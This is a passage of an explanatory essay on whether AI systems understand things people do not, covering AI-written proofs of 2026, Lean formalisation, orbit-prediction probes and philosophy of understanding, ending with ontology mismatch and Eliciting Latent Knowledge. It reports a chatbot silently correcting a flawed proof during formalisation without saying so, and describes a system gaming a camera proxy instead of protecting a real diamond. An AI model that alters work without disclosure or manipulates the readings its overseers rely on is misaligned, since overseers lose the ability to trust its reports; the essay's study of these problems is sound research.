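Researchers used the network to find that a pattern existed and which inputs mattered. They came up with the concept of the natural slope themselves, and nobody showed that the network computes anything like it internally. Delavari and colleagues similarly used their retinal images as a source of hypotheses. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in a review that conventional statistics would probably have been enough to find the knot result. He may well be right, in which case less credit is due to the network, but the theorem is unaffected.

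The counterexamples matter more for judging patterns that have no proof. Every dataset the team tried supported the conjecture, just as almost every ordinary game of Go supports KataGo's judgement of living groups, but someone had to construct the exceptions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

By 2026, AI systems were writing whole proofs. This changes the problem of extracting concepts from them, because a proof must use terms that mathematicians share. Each step must follow from axioms or earlier steps, and any new term must be defined using existing ones. A reader can therefore check a proof line by line without seeing why anyone would have thought of it. By contrast, AlphaGo's move 37, the usual comparison for machine creativity, came with no argument that anyone could check.

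Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the code only if every step follows. An expert must still check that the code states the intended theorem, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

The proof checker Lean can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found ten existing papers with solutions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an online briefing.

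Stronger results came in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *an openai model solved famous math* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself". In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included answers to two more Erdős problems. The system produced the arguments, and OpenAI staff prepared the manuscripts and the Lean code.

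The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### How the Navier–Stokes proof works

The most famous result came on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla p-\nu\Delta u=f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

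Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ is an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth force can set a resting fluid in motion and make its speed infinite at a point. This settles Clay's version of the problem, which allows an outside force. It leaves open whether a fluid with friction can break down with no force acting on it.

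Finding a flow that breaks down is easy if the force can be anything. Any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite solves the equations if $f$ is defined as the left-hand side of the first equation, computed for that flow. But $f$ will normally become infinite too, so the choice of force imposes the breakdown. The difficulty is finding such a flow for which $f$ stays smooth.

A toy equation shows what this requires. A single quantity $x$ grows at the rate $x^2 + f$, and the goal is to find a solution that becomes infinite at time 1.

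| Proposed solution $x$ | Its rate of growth | $x^2$ | Force needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac{2}{1-t}$ | $\frac{2}{(1-t)^2}$ | $\frac{4}{(1-t)^2}$ | $-\frac{2}{(1-t)^2}$, infinite at time 1 |
| $\frac{1}{1-t}+(1-t)$ | $\frac{1}{(1-t)^2}-1$ | $\frac{1}{(1-t)^2}+2+(1-t)^2$ | $-3-(1-t)^2$, smooth |

In the second row, the infinite parts of the growth rate and of $x^2$ are equal and cancel. The remaining force changes gradually from −4 to −3 as $x$ goes to infinity.

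OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks. Its energy stays finite because the fast region becomes so small. For example, if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the energy in that region halves. Acceleration, pressure, friction and the transfer of momentum all become enormous, and they must cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. In the toy equation this has to happen at each moment, but in a fluid it has to happen at each point in space as well, for the force and all its rates of change.

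About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model found the proof by working together for 88 hours and exchanging 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

### Two proofs of one theorem

OpenAI published a 166-page written proof alongside the Lean code and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match.

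In one small example, researchers gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x=0$, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was correct, even though the written proof was still wrong.

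In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of a solution and its first $m$ derivatives (rates of change) using $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result requires $m+5$, so it proves less than the paper claims. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the pressure, using a method that avoids a theorem the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

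These differences are in intermediate steps, so they give little reason to doubt the theorem. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

The mismatch matters more to anyone who wants to learn from the proof. Few people can follow a long argument in Lean, so a reader will study the written version, which no computer has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating every possible text from ordinary mathematical language into Lean is harder than any problem a computer can solve, though particular texts may be much easier. When they told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it found the extra derivative in about three minutes.

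### The autumn results

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are arranged in 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, used a swarm of agents. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

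Errors appeared quickly. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time.

On 26 October the company announced three more. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the smallest region in which a needle can turn to point in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain problems can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. The third aims to prove that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces of nature, is mathematically sound. That is the first half of another Clay prize problem, and the proof doesn't address the second half, the mass gap.

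| Result | Announced | Position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | Lean code published. Outside readers accept that it proves the theorem, but it differs from the written proof |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Lean versions of about 42% of main results. OpenAI's outside advisory group has not endorsed the findings |
| Kakeya conjecture | 26 October | Proof published for experts to study |
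| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Written proof and Lean code published, with three specialists leading a review |
| Yang–Mills existence | 26 October | Lean code published and accepted by a committee of five physicists that OpenAI convened. Written proof still secret |

The Yang–Mills committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The committee members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

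### New ideas or finished programmes

Mathematicians who have followed the Navier–Stokes result mostly credit its main idea to people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years constructing flows that break down, each built from an infinite series of layers that behave well individually. Their difficulty was that the smooth forces needed for each layer can add up to one that isn't smooth, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains.

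Suppose, for illustration, that the force on layer $n$ has strength $1/2^n$ and changes over a distance of $1/4^n$. The strengths add up to a finite total, but the force on layer $n$ varies at a rate of about $2^n$, which grows without limit as the layers get smaller. To keep the total force smooth, the strength has to shrink much faster than the distance. The missing step was to find a cascade in which it does.

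Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models to build on the same work and solve several related problems, including breakdown with a smooth force in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

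It isn't certain that OpenAI's agents took the same route. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the affair, Buckmaster believes they did, while Alpöge thinks the proof looks more like a different Euler proof the pair had. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, so they probably had access to the published papers from Madrid.

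The Yang–Mills proof has a similar history. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." If he is right, the model succeeded mainly by doing a lot of difficult work that people had lacked the time or patience to finish. Of the sources of superhuman ability that Schut and colleagues list, this is closest to more computation.

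*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) proves a smaller result of the same kind, for fluid moving through a porous material. The mathematicians supplied the ideas for adapting the earlier construction, while Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants. Claude's first version was needlessly complicated and stayed closer to the structure of the older proof.

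The machine proofs could still contain a new idea. Witten's remark covers only the strategy, and the step that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not complete may have needed a trick that nobody has yet identified in the 166 pages. For most of the October manuscripts, no specialist has published an assessment. The proofs with the best expert testimony concern famous problems, on which people had already made the most progress. A machine would have more room for a new idea on a question that few people had studied, but fewer experts could recognise it.

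A related goal is for a machine to change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. King describes this as an unresolved challenge since the 1970s, when programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM tried to generate mathematical concepts. An invented concept would be easier to find in a proof than in AlphaZero's activations, because it would have to appear as a definition or a lemma.

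### Checking and understanding

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows. Understanding the proof requires knowing which steps are crucial, why they work here, and where else they might work, and Lean's output can make that harder. People usually leave unneeded steps out of the proofs they write, but the Navier–Stokes code proves an estimate of the pressure that it apparently never uses.

A finished proof also leaves out how its author found it. For ten of the October families, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The summaries might help mathematicians see why the model tried a particular step, though a summary can make the search look tidier than it was.

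In mathematics, the transfer test is that people who have understood a machine's idea should be able to use it to prove something else without the machine. Two months is too short to expect much of this, but some follow-up work has begun. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which appeared in November, cites OpenAI's manuscript and uses rapidly oscillating pulses to correct the error left by an approximate solution. It acknowledges AI help in preparing and polishing the text.

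Many mathematicians blame the AI companies for the slow progress. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, they complained that the companies were flooding the field with papers that people could barely understand. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said there that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

OpenAI gave outside specialists a larger role in reviewing the proof on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Two of the three specialists leading the review, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. The proof contains an algorithm that counts solutions without trying every combination, so the reviewers can study a method as well as the result. Inc. Russia, citing The Verge, reports that the reviewers also published an open letter asking how mathematicians should credit the people who check and explain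 such results.

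## Whether these systems understand something people do not

No case so far passes all four tests for a superhuman concept: it was new to people, the machine uses it, people can learn it, and it holds in unusual cases.

| Case | Novelty | Use | Transfer | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon's opening split | New value for a known move | Its estimates chose the moves, but nobody altered a representation | Experts adopted it, with no controlled trial | Won tournaments |
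| AlphaGo's move 37 | New value for a known move | Outsiders can't test it without the networks | Opening play improved once strong programs were public, perhaps through memorising | Untested |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Rare in human games, but grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles unaided | Untested for the new concepts | Scores rose from 25% to 47%, with no comparison group | Tested only on similar puzzles |
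| KataGo's judgement of living groups | None, since beginners have the concept | Nobody altered it | Nothing to teach | Fails on rings |
| Protein model features | Named features match known biology | Shown for a known repeat | Untested | Related structure predictors fail on altered binding sites |
| Sex from eye photographs | Eye doctors started at chance | Untested inside the network | Scores rose from 52% to 66%, with no comparison group | Five differences held up on 400 more photographs |
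| Race from X-rays | Radiologists thought it impossible | Unknown | Nobody has a cue to teach | Mostly holds at new hospitals |
| DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's | New link between known quantities | Estimated only | Works as a formula | Tested on 25 people |
| Natural slope of a knot | New, but mathematicians devised it | Attribution showed which inputs mattered | Led to a theorem | Proved, after a repair |
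| The proofs of 2026 | New theorems, often on human strategies | Not studied | Follow-up work has just begun | The proofs cover every case they claim |

The evidence in the column for use is the weakest. Simon and Zou strengthened a protein model's features for a repeat, which changed its prediction further along the chain, but biochemists already knew about that repeat. Nobody seems to have done the same with a concept that was new to people.

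The evidence for novelty is strongest in eye photographs and X-rays, where researchers know least about what the network uses. In mathematics every step is written out, but the ideas that experts have traced so far came mostly from people. The results in games and mathematics can also be checked independently of the network, by who wins the game or whether the proof is valid. A patient's record can confirm that a network's answer was right, but not whether the network relied on signs in the patient's body or on traces of the hospital's X-ray machine.

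### The argument in four steps

The argument that one of these systems understands something people do not runs as follows:

1. The system does better than people at a task.
2. The best explanation is that it has a representation that people lack.
3. It uses that representation flexibly, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
4. To have such a representation and use it flexibly is to understand.

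The claim that these systems outperform people is well supported for Go, chess and the prediction of protein structures. It is less impressive for X-rays, because the radiologists had never practised the task, which they thought was impossible. The other three claims need more support.

### Good predictions without the expected law

Superhuman performance doesn't always need a new representation. Search may have found move 37 without any new idea in AlphaGo's networks. Even a network that predicts superbly without search may lack the concept that a scientist would expect to find in it, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found when they tested a model of planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

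Vafa and colleagues modeled their test on an episode in physics. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to problems that Kepler's geometry can't handle. The researchers asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would learn anything like Newton's law.

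Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stayed where they were.

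According to Newton, the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers gave the trained model the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits and trained it further to predict the force at the rest. A model that had already learned the quantities in Newton's law should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

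They next trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and drew five samples of its predictions. For each sample they ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the model's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\Big/\left(\frac1r+m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
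| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so doubling a planet's distance would not change the force on it. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

A light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the model could not have worked out that mass from positions. To keep the test fair, Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from every test orbit, which left distance as the only thing that changed. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was again nonsense.

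Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, tests whether a network uses the information it holds when it learns something new, which an ordinary probe does not. They made 100 small data sets, each pairing orbits with a different simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. They trained the model on each set in turn and had it make predictions for other orbits. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

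Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, but the five formulas are probably not enough evidence for that. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, and if the model's predictions are mostly error, the formula will change with the sample. The paper does show that the model predicted forces badly even though its orbits were nearly perfect.

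Researchers found a similar result with the board game Othello. Models trained to predict the next move nearly always chose a legal one. When the researchers trained such a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one, so the model had learned enough about the board to predict the next move.

In a small test in the same study, three language models from 2025 received ten true force values from each of five orbits and had to fill in the rest. Most of their answers were poor, although Newton's law appears often in their training text. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so this result may be out of date.

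These results do not show that the orbit model had no reusable representation. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can test only for a candidate that people can write down beforehand. It could show that Newton's law was missing, but it could not have found a law that no physicist knows.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the earlier model failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that its learned symbols gave a map of space too rough for reliable distances.

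They fixed this by feeding in coordinates as plain numbers and adding a little noise during training. The force still did not emerge clearly until they changed how much earlier input the model could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the model's activations. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Positions the model could see | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse | Predictions far ahead |
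|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

A model given only two positions of a planet has to work out the force on it to predict the next one. Suppose the planet moves along a line from 10 to 13 in one step. With no force on it, it would reach 16 in the next step. If it reaches 15 instead, a model that predicts this correctly has to work out the difference of −1 from the planet's position, and that difference is due to gravity. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

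Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's law needs two. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) had warned that people who build a program to rediscover a known law know what they are looking for, and may steer the program towards it without meaning to. A physicist who did not yet have Newton's law would have had no reason to prefer two positions to the longer window, especially as the longer window predicted better.

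The model that computed the force made worse predictions, which is a problem for anyone who infers deep representations from good predictions. An ellipse is still a good concept, and people had it before the law of gravitation. But if training rewards only prediction, the network may settle on whatever predicts best over the examples it sees. The protein models that recognise a family and put ATP in its usual place seem to have done the same.

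So the claim that a system has learned a new representation has to be justified case by case. The evidence is fairly strong for the backgammon split, because TD-Gammon hardly looked ahead, and for the eye photographs, because the network led researchers to differences that held up in new patients. The evidence on move 37 is consistent with either a new idea or a long calculation.

### Insight in crows and Go programs

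Psychologists who study animals have often been fooled by clever behaviour, and in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) Marta Halina applies their standards for insight to AlphaGo. These psychologists look for the ability to simulate a course of action before trying it, and for a general grasp of how things work, such as knowing that wire bends, which an animal can apply to a new problem.

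In a 2002 study, a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Her behavior may have been closer to a routine than to the sudden insight it appeared to show. She sometimes tried to use the wrong end of a tool she had modified, and researchers later found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild.

Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first capacity, because its tree search counts as simulation, but lacks the second. AlphaGo learned only the standard game on a 19×19 board under one set of rules. Human players adapt easily to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, but AlphaGo can't play it successfully. People also chose the form of its input, a stack of 48 grids showing features such as each group's liberties. King makes the same point about predictive models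 in science, which generally use a representation chosen by people and do not necessarily revise it.

Halina doesn't think this rules out creativity, because general concepts can also be a handicap. Go players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", and a player who has relied on one for years may stop seeing the exceptions. AlphaGo sometimes plays repeatedly along the second line. Halina credits it with what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the space of ideas in which people think about a problem. AlphaGo does seem to have changed how Go players think, but this is weak evidence that the program itself is creative, since an unexpected fossil can change how biologists think even though it has no ideas.

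### How much a brittle failure proves

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a failure by BERT, an early language model. BERT scored almost as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers then found that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped give away the right one. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

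KataGo's trouble with rings is less damning than BERT's failure, because KataGo's substitute for the concept of a living group works in nearly every game, whereas BERT's whole score on that test seems to have come from the shortcut. Brittle systems can be judged by how much of their ability remains once the shortcut stops working. The network that recognises hospitals instead of pneumonia keeps almost none of its ability.

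These failures also concern concepts that people already have. KataGo's mistakes about rings are weak evidence about whether its judgement of a fifth-line shoulder hit is general. That would be harder to test, because nobody knows beforehand where a new concept ought to hold, whereas a beginner knows that a ring can die and can recognise the mistake. Researchers could test a game concept by building odd positions and letting strong programs play them out, but for a biological concept they would have to run experiments.

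David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, treats understanding as a matter of degree in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), so his view can account for both the successes and the failures. On his account, a system understands some property of a subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the subject and supports good predictions. A regularity is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance, so memorising the data alone does not count as understanding.

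Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but in a fractured way. Their representations don't line up with the natural variables of the subject, and their competence is spread over many local pieces instead of following from a few principles. This fits the way KataGo learned to handle rings one kind at a time. It also weakens the sense of "understand". Freeborn says he is not analysing the everyday word, and that meeting his conditions may not be enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

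### What understanding requires

Experiments are least able to settle the claim that flexible use amounts to understanding. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 480 researchers in language processing split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that such disputes often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from disagreement about the evidence.

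On one view, understanding is an ability, and a system that handles new cases well needs nothing more to count as understanding. Freeborn's account is a careful version of this view, and AlphaZero does well on it within chess. The difficulty is deciding which new cases count, since AlphaGo meets the standard if they are ordinary Go positions but not if they include Tibetan Go.

A second view ties understanding to explanations. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whose theory Krenn and colleagues adopt, hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gravity can tell that a planet will speed up as it nears the sun, without solving an equation. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why something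 is so means being able to work with its explanation, such as by putting it in one's own words and using it to reach the right conclusion in a similar case.

When AlphaZero's network ranks a good move highly with the search turned off, it does something a little like seeing consequences without calculation. But it has no theory whose consequences it could see, and it can't follow or give an explanation. The systems that wrote the proofs of 2026 come closer to understanding on this view, because a proof is a kind of explanation and they can answer questions about it. The Navier–Stokes proof complicates this, because the written argument differs in several steps from the one the computer checked, and the paper alone doesn't show which of the two the system would rely on in a new problem.

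On a third view, understanding has to be something one can pass on. Krenn and colleagues describe three roles for machines in science: a microscope that reveals data people could not otherwise get, a source of inspiration, and an agent that understands for itself. They had found no example of an agent by 2022; they called AlphaFold, for instance, an oracle. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) reports that one of their conditions for an agent is that it can "transfer its understanding to a human expert".

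The grandmaster study does not show that AlphaZero meets this condition, because the researchers chose the puzzles and designed the lesson. The retinal network played an even smaller part in teaching. Requiring a system to pass on its understanding also seems too strict as a definition, because a brilliant player who is hopeless at explaining chess still understands it. The requirement works better as a test, though a system can fail it for reasons unrelated to understanding.

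Mitchell and Krakauer would rather stop asking whether machines meet the standard of human understanding. Human understanding, as they describe it, builds small causal models from little data, as when physics moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's laws. Systems such as AlphaZero and AlphaFold use statistical patterns at a scale people can't match, which might be a different kind of understanding, suited to different problems.

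This position is sensible, but it makes the argument's conclusion easier to reach. If there are several modes of understanding, "AlphaFold understands something about proteins that people do not" may mean only that it predicts shapes that people can't, which nobody disputes. The more interesting claim is that AlphaFold has a general idea about proteins that biologists would recognise as an idea if they saw it. That claim still needs the evidence missing from the table.

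### What connects a model to its subject

People may also learn about the world from a model that understands nothing. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to this is often a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the network's opacity. A scientist who has good evidence of this connection can do without the details of the computation.

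Nobody can follow the arithmetic inside a network that reads eye photographs, but some of the differences it led researchers to find held up in new patients. That lowered the link uncertainty without making the network more transparent. Goodfire, by contrast, knows which quantity matters in the Alzheimer's classifier but can't be sure that it reflects the disease.

Sullivan's critics reply that this yields understanding only in a weak sense, and that explaining why something happens requires more. Sullivan has since gone further, and in *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares these models to toy models, which scientists find useful even though they don't resemble what they stand for. Sara Pernille Jensen, in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), would rather treat them as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without giving its mechanism. Kepler's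 ellipses are the standard example. This comparison suits AlphaFold better, because a toy model is simple and gets the details wrong on purpose, while AlphaFold is enormously complicated and gets most of them right.

Both comparisons count against treating a network's internal categories as discoveries about nature, since a model can predict well using categories that don't correspond to anything in particular.

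### Skill without a short description

Some of a chess engine's skill may also consist of a very large number of small adjustments, with no idea behind them that could be taught. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes an engine's reasoning as spread over millions of parameters, in ways that don't match the vocabulary of human chess. People usually treat this mismatch as a problem of translation, which assumes that there is an idea to translate.

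A counting argument shows that a skill can have no useful summary. If a task has $N$ situations, each with a yes-or-no answer, a full list of answers takes $N$ bits. There are $2^N$ possible lists but fewer than $2^{N-9}$ descriptions at least ten bits shorter than a list. Fewer than one list in 512 can therefore be shortened by ten bits or more, so a list chosen at random almost certainly has no useful summary.

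Chess is not random, of course. Its rules fit on a page, and a program that searched every line to the end would play perfectly, so perfect chess has a very short description. But nobody could ever run it. What a player needs is a description that is short and also quick to apply, and she may have to give up some accuracy to get one. The ending of two bishops against a knight, which Thompson's table solved, shows the trade:

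| Way of playing the ending | Length | Work per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess plus a complete search | A page | Far too much for a person | Perfect |
| Thompson's table | About 121 million entries | One look-up | Perfect |
| Roycroft's count of the knight's jumps | A sentence or two, plus his skill | Little | Won 8 of 10, slowly |

A Go-playing neural network is tiny compared with the roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions in Go, so it must have captured regularities, and on Freeborn's account it therefore has some understanding. But it is still far too large for a person to learn. It could also hold real patterns without containing any concepts as Schut and colleagues define them, which are units of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in them.

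Some evidence suggests that these systems' advantage may be a long list of details rather than a few short ideas. ELF OpenGo, for example, kept improving long after its agreement with professionals had stopped rising. But such lists have contained short ideas before. The backgammon split takes one sentence to explain, and the knot network's complicated function turned out to depend mainly on one simple ratio.

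With the eye photographs, people who had learned five differences scored far below the best network. A formula using about 40 standard measurements seems to fall in between, though the scores come from different data and aren't strictly comparable. The 40 measurements would do better than the five differences if the signal were hundreds of faint differences, but also if eye doctors had never measured the one thing that matters most. A search might find a shorter description of the signal, but no general method can prove that none exists.

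## Ontology mismatch and eliciting latent knowledge

If a system's skill has no short description in human terms, its overseers can't easily check its reasoning. They could still ask it factual questions, such as whether a building is safe, but the answers would have to be translated from the system's ontology, the basic categories in which it models the world, into the overseers' own. An ontology mismatch occurs when the two sets of categories don't correspond.

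### A goal that loses its meaning

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes what can happen when a system's categories change. Suppose programmers tell a system to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The system then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to things its new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the system can't plan towards the goal until the crisis is resolved.

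His remedy is to map each state of the new model to states of the old one, so that a new state is worth whatever the matching old states were worth. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, then learns that the corridor has five. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

A computer searched for the map that best allows each model to be used in place of the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, uses that model to predict the effect of a step, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The goal of De Blanc's agent was to stand at the right end, and the last column applies his map to a different goal.

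| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end of the corridor still has a clear counterpart after the change, but old cell 2 does not. In the four-cell corridor, cell 2 was both "one step from the left" and "a third of the way along", so nobody had to choose between the two descriptions. The structure of the corridor doesn't determine which one the programmers meant.

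De Blanc admits that his method is makeshift and too slow for large models. It also needs both models written out as lists of states, which a neural network doesn't provide.

Yudkowsky (2015) posed a similar problem in *Diamond maximizer*, asking how to specify a system that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The goal sounds easy to define. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But a LessWrong page describes a case in which the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic and the system later discovers nuclear physics. Its new model may then contain protons, neutrons and electrons but no entry for carbon.

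A chemist could repair that goal by replacing "carbon atom" with "atom whose nucleus has six protons". The replacement would be much longer if the model contained only fields that vary from point to point. If the model used categories that no physicist had thought of, nobody would know how to begin writing one.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the system's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc objects that designers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the system may manipulate. For example, a system whose goal is for its camera to show a diamond can succeed even when no diamond is there.

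### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) bases its problem on such a camera. The report came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded to work on making AI systems do what people intend.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with equipment too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system contains a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tries many sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

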